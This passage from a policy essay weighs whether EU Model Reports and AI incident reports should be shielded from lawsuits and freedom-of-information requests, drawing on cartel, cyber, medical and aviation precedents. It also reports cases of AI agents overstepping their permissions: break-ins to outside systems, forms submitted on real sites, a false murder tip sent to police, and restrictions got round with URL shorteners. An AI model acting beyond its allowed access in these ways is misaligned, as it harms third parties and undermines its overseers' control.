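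**Voluntary opinions** are different because the report may be the only place where they exist. Signatories of the Code of Practice must explain why they consider a launch acceptable, so they can't omit all their reasoning. But if an engineer privately suspects that the tests missed the worst conversations, the AI Office would struggle to prove that the company withheld that suspicion. The expected penalty for withholding it is then close to zero, so even a small added downside to disclosure is enough to make silence the better choice for the company. The AI Office loses useful information as a result, since a doubt about the tests may be more useful to it than another test result.

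Reporting **staff dissent** to a regulator sometimes creates new evidence for litigants. If the two employees emailed their advice to delay the launch, including it in the report adds little to what the emails already show, but if they only gave it aloud, the report creates a written record of it.

The developer can't be sure that what it leaves out will stay secret, though. The AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies to report possible breaches, which 高 lists among the tools that came with the office's new powers. If the two employees used it, a report claiming that everyone had supported the launch would look misleading and could lead to a fine. A report that didn't mention the staff's views might not, because it may contain no false statement.

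The usual argument about logs reverses when a developer is deciding whether to run a test. There is no log for a court to order until the developer runs the test, so the whole result adds to its exposure, not just the way a report describes it. Keeping the Model Report secret wouldn't help, because a court could still order the log.

Some invented figures show what a developer might gain by not testing. Suppose that without a test, each of 1,000 claimants has a 10% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay €50 million. If it runs the test, finds the fault and does nothing, each claimant's chance rises to 20% and the developer expects to pay €100 million. If it fixes the fault in time to prevent half of the injuries, only 500 people can sue, and it again expects to pay €50 million.

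On these figures the test pays for itself only if the developer can prevent more than half of the injuries. A company that thinks it probably won't delay a launch therefore has the most reason not to test. The law makes skipping the test less attractive, because developers of the most advanced models have to assess systemic risks and can't plead ignorance of a fault that standard tests would have revealed. But the law can't require a test that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer's own curiosity may be the only safeguard against new dangers.

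### When records help the developer

A report can also lower a claimant's chance of winning, though the example has so far assumed that evidence always helps the claimant. The report may show that the developer ran sensible tests, took the results seriously and had reasons for its decision. If the passage cut each claimant's chance from 20% to 19%, reporting would save the developer €5 million before the AI Office did anything.

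Such records help a developer most against a claim of negligence or a demand for punitive damages. They help less under the Product Liability Directive, where liability doesn't depend on carelessness. Withheld or missing records can hurt the developer under either kind of law, because they can lead a European court to presume a defect or make a jury suspicious about a deleted log.

Searching for problems can also produce reassuring evidence. After disclosing its models' three break-ins in July, Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found some that its own search had missed. These revealed a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. A claimant could use the fourth break-in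 as evidence, but the company could use the result of the wider search, which it couldn't have obtained without risking finding more problems.

Investors can also push a company towards disclosure, because American securities law lets them sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk. The State of AI argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus differ from its earlier talk of danger because the company made them under threat of liability. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger considerably. Both could be right, since a company can mention a risk to avoid a lawsuit and still describe it as mildly as possible. Companies would probably describe risks in much the same way in a Model Report.

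### What developers, lawyers and regulators have revealed

There is very little direct evidence about whether AI developers fear litigants or regulators more. No public study seems to have interviewed developers' lawyers, as researchers did for cyber incidents. The existing evidence mostly concerns total exposure.

OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, is the clearest sign that a developer cares about lawsuits. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic opposed it. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and it was still in committee in April, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

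The protection would apply only if the developer hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A developer would therefore lower its legal exposure by publishing these reports. The bill might do less to encourage candour, because a bland report could satisfy the publication requirement.

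Any company would like to be liable for less, so OpenAI's support for the bill isn't evidence that lawsuits make its reports less frank. The bill also wouldn't affect a claim by one family, which is the kind of case OpenAI is facing over ChatGPT.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about governments as well as liability. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's warning that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This suggests that speaking openly about danger can hurt a company politically, apart from any lawsuit. But the prospectus has about 94 pages of risks, by Nolan's count, and a company has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so readers can't tell from the list which risks worry its managers most.

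In their responses to the Commission's consultation on its enforcement rules, however, the trade associations CCIA Europe and BSA worried about how the Commission would handle business secrets, which sounds more like a fear of competitors than of injured people. But a trade association is unlikely to say publicly that its members want to keep evidence from bereaved families, so its not mentioning litigants isn't very informative.

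Lawyers who write about the AI Act mention the risks from both regulators and litigants. Mätzler treats the AI Office's first information requests as a sign of active enforcement that raises expectations of developers. The law firm act legal raises a concern about litigants when it doubts the Commission's assurance on incident reports. These articles aren't the private advice that lawyers give clients, which is normally confidential.

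Regulators haven't supplied much evidence either. Bot Mutiny relayed the AI Office's view that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered too little, but that view doesn't explain why. The companies may have held something back because they feared litigants, or for another reason. Or they may have sent everything they thought relevant and misjudged what officials wanted.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before announcing it. Reuters reported that it did. But 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

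### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on things its Claude models had done on other organisations' websites without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
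- getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using services that shorten web addresses to get past limits on one of its tools.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip.

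The report includes explanation that a bare log wouldn't. Anthropic acknowledged that its instructions to the model "did not rule out form submissions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). That sentence would help the lawyer of anyone who sued over the tip. Philadelphia's police department soon publicly criticised the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip as "unacceptable".

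So a developer published an unflattering explanation even though litigants could use it. That counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which fear of lawsuits keeps companies from admitting anything that others haven't already exposed. It is a weaker test of how much litigants deter such admissions, because few people could claim to have suffered a loss. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and the police had treated the tip as spam. In the earlier calculation, both the number of claimants and the average damages were probably close to zero.

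It is also unclear how voluntary the disclosure was. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure, while Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified each agency, so the people most likely to complain knew about the incidents anyway.

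Anthropic said it published to be transparent. It left out the organisations' names and limited the detail about each case because the organisations had asked it to and because identifying them could expose weaknesses in their systems. This also left potential claimants with less information, whether or not anyone at the company had considered that.

A competitor's earlier disclosure may also have mattered. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers the July incidents, which Anthropic found by reviewing its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Once one company admits to a problem, customers and officials start asking the others about it, and a company that has already checked can answer them. The fine and damages in the calculation don't account for this pressure, which could encourage candour even if no regulator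 or court ever saw the records.

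## Could reports be protected without blocking injured people's claims?

If lawsuits and publicity make developers' reports vaguer, lawmakers could keep the reports away from claimants, journalists or both. But an injured person may need the same report to win compensation. The EU has faced this problem with the confessions companies make in cartel cases.

### How the EU treats cartel confessions

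In 2008 Germany's competition authority fined three makers of decor paper and five individuals a total of €62 million. Decor paper forms the surface of furniture boards and laminate floors. Pfleiderer, a manufacturer that had bought more than €60 million worth of it from the three companies in three years, asked for the authority's whole file to prepare a claim. The authority withheld what the confessing companies had volunteered. A local court in Bonn was inclined to let Pfleiderer's lawyer read that material too, but first asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed it.

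In *Pfleiderer v Bundeskartellamt* (2011), the Court of Justice left national judges to decide case by case whether claimants could read companies' confessions to cartels. The judges had to weigh the risk that access would make companies less willing to confess against the role of damages claims in discouraging cartels. The Bonn court then gave access to a non-confidential version of the file but withheld the confessing companies' statements and evidence, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog.

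Under Austrian law, outsiders could see the cartel court's file only if every party to the case agreed. The parties could refuse without giving a reason, and judges could not weigh the competing interests. When an association of printing businesses asked for the file on a cartel in printing chemicals, all the parties refused.

The Court of Justice, in *Bundeskartellamt v Donau Chemie AG* (2013), rejected the Austrian rule because it was rigid. Refusing every document could make compensation impossible for victims who had no other evidence. The Court also rejected releasing every document, which would expose business secrets and could discourage cooperation. A general fear that companies would stop confessing didn't justify withholding evidence that victims needed, so a judge had to find strong reasons for withholding each document.

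This was fair to victims, but a company deciding whether to confess couldn't predict how a judge would later weigh its statement. EU lawmakers therefore replaced much of the balancing with fixed classes of evidence in *Directive 2014/104/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Damages Directive.

| Evidence in the authority's file | Example | When can a court order disclosure? |
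|---|---|---|
| Confessions and settlement submissions | A company's account of its part in the cartel | Never |
| Documents written for the authority's proceedings | Answers to the authority's questions; its formal charges | After the authority closes its proceedings |
| Other evidence, including pre-existing documents | Emails between the cartel's members | At any time |

A company can't put a document in the first class just by calling it a confession. If the claimant objects, the judge can read the document privately to check whether it is one. If only part of it qualifies, the rest falls into one of the other classes. Claimants also can't use a confession that they obtained solely through access to the authority's file.

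The European Parliament and Council explain in the directive's recitals that they limited the absolute ban to voluntary, self-incriminating statements so that it wouldn't unduly interfere with compensation. Migani, a legal scholar, still finds the ban inconsistent with the directive's aim of fully compensating victims.

In an Austrian case, prosecutors investigating construction companies obtained the companies' confessions from the competition authorities and added them to a criminal file that injured parties could normally read. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* (2025) kept the confessions closed to people seeking compensation. But the ban didn't cover documents and information that the companies had supplied to explain or prove what they confessed.

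#### Which class would a Model Report belong to?

The second class seems closest. A developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office to launch a product, not to confess to anything, and signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to submit it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about their agents' break-ins also fit the second class almost exactly. An early, voluntary warning about an incident is more like a confession, though the developer may not have broken any law.

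The cartel rules would help a family suing over a chatbot less than they help a cartel's customers. Those customers can often rely on an authority's decision that the cartel existed, which courts in the same country must accept, so they need other evidence mainly to show what they lost. The AI Office will rarely have decided anything about a chatbot before a family sues, so the family will usually have to prove the defect without such a decision.

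### Reports on cyberattacks, medical errors and flights

#### Cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, will require American companies that run essential services to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The duty isn't in force yet. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the detailed rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Companies can report voluntarily, and an older programme can protect what they submit.

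CIRCIA exempts the compulsory reports from federal and state records laws. Claimants can't obtain them in discovery, and neither side can use them as evidence. The same limits on discovery and evidence cover drafts and other records that a company creates only to prepare a report. Records with any other purpose stay open to discovery, and people can still sue the company over the attack.

The words "sole purpose" make the protection quite narrow. If a hacked company hires investigators and uses their findings both to repair its systems and to write its report, the investigators' document isn't protected. The lawyers who told investigators not to write anything down would therefore have little reason to change their advice.

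CISA's 2024 proposal for the rule would also deny the protection to information that a company supplies only after a subpoena, so a company would be better off reporting when asked than waiting for one.

#### Medical errors

Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, which collect them from many hospitals and look for patterns. These organisations aren't regulators. Federal law protects this "patient safety work product" from records requests, discovery and use as evidence, with a few exceptions. In a criminal case, for example, a judge can allow disclosure after privately confirming that the material contains evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

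Medical records aren't protected, and neither is information that the hospital keeps separately. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation doesn't change that.

In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services warned that some hospitals appeared to be stretching the protection by storing records required by other laws only in their protected systems, then refusing to hand them over. In its view, information a hospital prepares to meet an outside legal duty isn't protected. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court took a similar position on incident reports required by state law, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*.

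The American rule protects the extra analysis that hospitals volunteer, but patients can still get the records that hospitals have to keep. Under that approach, an AI developer's compulsory incident report wouldn't be protected.

#### Flights

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report dangerous occurrences in aviation within 72 hours. Governments and companies may use the information only to maintain or improve safety, and may not use or share it to attribute blame or liability.

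The Dutch broadcaster RTL asked the government for the 2014 occurrence reports about Ukraine to learn what the authorities had known about flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine that year. The government found three reports but refused to release them. In *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), the Court of Justice held that neither the public nor the media had a right to such information in any form.

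The Court accepted that secrecy may be necessary to keep the trust of people who report, but it did not discuss any evidence that secrecy has this effect. It considered the restriction proportionate partly because journalists could look for information elsewhere. Authorities can also publish anonymised reports, and investigators must publish a final report on an accident. Courts and certain authorities can release protected accident records if the benefit outweighs the harm to safety investigations.

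| Protected material | Blocks access requests? | Blocks court orders? | Blocks use as evidence? | Do the underlying facts stay available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel confessions | Not under the Damages Directive | Yes | Yes, if obtained solely from the authority's file | Yes |
| CIRCIA reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in records made for other purposes |
| Patient safety work product | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, including medical records |
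| Aviation occurrence reports | Yes | Mostly, but courts can release some accident records | Yes, for blame or liability | Yes, from other sources |

The last column matters most to an injured person. An air crash leaves wreckage and leads to a public investigation, and a patient has medical records. A chatbot user has the conversations, but evidence of how often the same thing happened to others is on the developer's servers. Protecting AI reports in the same way would therefore be fair only if developers also had to keep good logs.

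### Proposals for AI incidents

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) recommends that developers share more information about incidents, including with each other. The paper acknowledges that a company may not want to go first, because doing so risks its reputation while its competitors learn from its mistakes.

Later proposals have looked at who should report and who should receive the reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. They discuss, among other choices, whether reporters stay anonymous and whether a regulator runs the system.

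American aviation has a system that separates reporting from regulation. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish the people who filed them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

An AI version could collect engineers' doubts that would never reach a Model Report. Anonymity would be harder, though, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. A report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki would point to OpenAI even if it didn't name the company. A separate body would also have to pass serious dangers on to the AI Office, or the office would know less than the body collecting the reports.

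Some American bills would protect the developer instead of the document. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from certain lawsuits over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors use it, if the developers publish specified documentation about their models. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would also protect developers from liability if they publish. Under such a law, an injured person might read everything about the fault and still have no claim against the developer.

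### Four designs for a Model Report

Suppose the family in the invented example is suing the developer in Germany, and a journalist has asked the Commission for the same Model Report. As before, item (a) is the 3% self-harm figure, (b) is the description of the filter, and (c) is the two employees' advice to delay the launch.

| Design | Effect on the journalist | Effect on the family | What is possible without a new law? |
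|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from access requests only | Loses the report | None | The Commission can claim a general presumption |
| Privilege for regulatory submissions only | None directly | Loses the report, keeps logs and emails | A judge can refuse the report in a particular case |
| Delayed release | Has to wait | Has to wait for the report, but not for the logs | The Commission can reconsider old reports; a judge can order the logs first |
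| Inspection by named advisers | None | Advisers read the report; the family sees what the judge allows | Judges can already do much of this for trade secrets |

#### Exempting reports from access requests only

The family is no worse off under this design, because it gets its evidence from the developer through the court. But the journalist, who might otherwise have obtained the 3% figure, receives no information. California's SB 53 already works this way for incident reports.

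EU lawmakers would have to write the exemption. Without it, the Commission can claim that a general presumption covers Model Reports. If the EU courts agreed, the effect would be much the same.

This would ease fears about competitors and newspapers but not about litigants, because a rule that keeps item (c) from journalists would not stop a jury from reading it.

EU aviation law requires each country to publish a yearly safety review with anonymised totals. The AI Office could now publish similar information, such as the number of serious incidents and the kinds of safeguard that failed, as far as Article 78 allows. The public would learn less than from the incident reports themselves, but would know whether incidents were becoming more common.

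#### Privilege for regulatory submissions only

An evidentiary privilege would stop the family from obtaining or using the report itself. The family could still get (a) and (b) from the developer's other records, but it would lose (c) if nobody had written the advice down anywhere else. It could try calling the employees as witnesses, but in a German court it would have to name them and say what they could testify about.

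The best argument for a privilege is that without one, the developer might never have written (c) down. In that case, neither the AI Office nor the family would have known about the advice. So whether the privilege leaves the family worse off depends on what the developer would have done without it.

Suppose that 100 Model Reports mention staff dissent when a privilege protects them, and that 40 of those would have mentioned it without the privilege. The AI Office then learns of 60 more disagreements, but claimants lose evidence in 40 cases. If 90 would have mentioned it without the privilege, the AI Office learns of only ten more, and claimants lose evidence in 90 cases. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

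By the same reasoning, the privilege should probably exclude facts that developers must report. The developer already risks a fine for hiding the 3% figure, so protecting that figure would do little to make it more candid. A narrower privilege could cover only doubts and disagreements that the developer had no duty to report, much as the patient safety rules protect voluntary analysis. The AI Office can't easily compel such information, so it has more to gain from protecting it.

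Either version needs EU legislation, but a judge can already refuse to order disclosure of the report in a particular case if the logs are enough.

An EU privilege wouldn't bind an American court, although it would give the developer a much clearer foreign law to cite when asking the judge to respect European interests. A developer facing lawsuits in California might therefore keep writing cautiously until American law protected the report too. The EU privilege could then deprive European families of evidence without making reports franker.

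#### Delayed release

The Damages Directive delays disclosure of its middle category of evidence until the authority has closed its case. That works for answers given in an investigation, but most Model Reports will never be part of one, so they would need a fixed period of delay.

Suppose the law kept a Model Report out of court for five years. The developer launched the chatbot in March 2027, so the family couldn't use the report until March 2032. If the user died in October 2027 and the family knew straight away what had happened and whom to blame, it would generally have to sue by October 2030. The family could first use the report 17 months after that deadline, and perhaps after the court had decided the case.

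The Damages Directive avoids this problem by pausing the time limit for claims while an authority investigates and for at least a year afterwards. A rule that delayed access to AI reports would need a similar pause, and the family would still wait years for compensation.

Delaying disclosure works best for the filter description, because competitors would learn little from a filter the developer had replaced. It does less to encourage candour about (c), because the employees' warning would be just as damaging in 2032, and could look even worse if more people had been harmed by then.

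Without new legislation, the Commission could promise to look again at old reports after a set period. A German judge could probably postpone a decision on the report while the AI Office was investigating, but couldn't impose a fixed five-year wait in every case.

#### Inspection by named advisers

Under this design, the family's lawyer and a technical expert would read the report before the family did. It could work like this:

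1. The judge orders the developer to produce the whole report.
2. The advisers promise in writing not to share it, and then read it.
3. They tell the judge which passages the family needs and why the logs aren't enough.
4. The developer responds, and the Commission can also give its view.
5. The judge releases the necessary passages to the family and decides who else may see them.

The Commission already uses a similar arrangement for the advisers of a developer it accuses of breaking the AI Act. The Bonn court in the Pfleiderer case had also planned to give access through the company's lawyer.

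Judges can adopt much of this now for trade secrets such as the filter. In Germany, the people allowed to see a secret must include someone from each side, so a judge couldn't let only advisers see it for the whole case. The 3% figure and the employees' advice may not be trade secrets, and the Product Liability Directive's special protections cover only trade secrets. The Damages Directive protects "confidential information" more generally, and its recitals mention closed hearings, redacted documents and summaries by experts. EU lawmakers could copy that wording into the Product Liability Directive without creating a privilege.

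The family would have to pay an expert, and might have to decide on a settlement offer without knowing everything its lawyer knew. The developer would still face the passages that hurt its case most, because those are the ones a judge is most likely to release. The design would reduce leaks and bad publicity, but do little to ease the developer's fear of losing in court.

Even so, this looks like the best place to start. It keeps the least evidence from injured people, and judges can try it before lawmakers decide whether a privilege is justified.

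### Objections to protecting reports

#### The right to a remedy

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people whose rights under EU law have been violated a right to an effective remedy in court. A family could argue that a right to compensation means little if the law prevents them from getting the evidence they need. Donau Chemie would support that argument, because the Court of Justice objected in that case to a rule that could keep evidence from victims who had no other way to prove their claims.

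The October 2025 judgment helps the developer. The Court allowed confessions to be withheld from injured people without requiring a judge to weigh their interests in each case, so a ban on disclosing one kind of document can be compatible with EU law. But the supporting documents could still be disclosed, and the Court held that people under criminal investigation must have access to confessions they need for their defence, unless a judge finds specific reasons to refuse.

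A privilege for AI reports would be hardest to defend if it covered the AI Office's own tests. The developer may have no copy of the results, and the family would then have no other way to get them. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the privilege to what the developer writes.

#### The right to documents

Article 42 of the Charter gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to the EU institutions' documents. Lawmakers can limit this right, but any limit must be proportionate and must preserve the essence of the right.

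In the RTL case, the Court applied those conditions to freedom of information and upheld the secrecy of aviation reports. An exemption for Model Reports might not meet the conditions as easily. RTL could read the crash investigators' published findings, but no law requires anyone to publish an account of what went wrong with an AI model. An exemption would be easier to justify if the AI Act also required a public report on each serious incident, with names and secrets removed where necessary.

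#### Hiding facts in protected reports

A company might deliberately record damaging facts only in a protected document. The hospitals that stored required records only in protected systems show that this risk is real. The usual remedy is to protect only what a company wrote for the authority and have a judge privately review documents whose status is unclear.

This works fairly well for test results such as the 3% figure, because the logs exist before anyone writes the report. If the logs were missing, the law could withdraw the privilege from the passage describing them, so that the developer would gain nothing by deleting evidence.

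Opinions are a harder problem. Suppose the developer's lawyers tell employees to put any doubts about the chatbot in a draft of the Model Report and nowhere else. Under a rule like CIRCIA's, the draft might be protected because its only purpose was to prepare the report. If so, claimants couldn't use the draft, whereas they might have been able to use the email an employee would otherwise have sent. Leaving drafts out of the privilege would help, but lawyers might then discourage employees from writing them.

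A developer could also try to use a protected report selectively, quoting to the judge the pages that show it tested the chatbot carefully while withholding the page about the employees. Lawmakers could keep the report out of evidence for both sides, as CIRCIA does, or end the privilege when the developer relies on any part of the report. The second option seems fairer, because a developer with a good safety record could cite that record, and the family could read the rest of the report.

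#### Losing public scrutiny

Lawsuits also inform people who have no claim of their own. Much of what the public knows about Meta's research on young users came from a leak and the lawsuits that followed. If a privilege kept Model Reports out of court, journalists could no longer learn what the reports contain from hearings or judgments, even if the access law stayed the same.

Regulators would face less scrutiny too. Suppose the AI Office received the report with the 3% figure in March and did nothing before the user died in October. The report would be the best evidence that officials knew of the danger. A privilege meant to encourage developers to be frank would also protect the AI Office from embarrassment, so officials who argue for one stand to benefit from it themselves. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by letting the European Ombudsman or a parliamentary committee read the protected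 reports and publish findings on how the AI Office responded.
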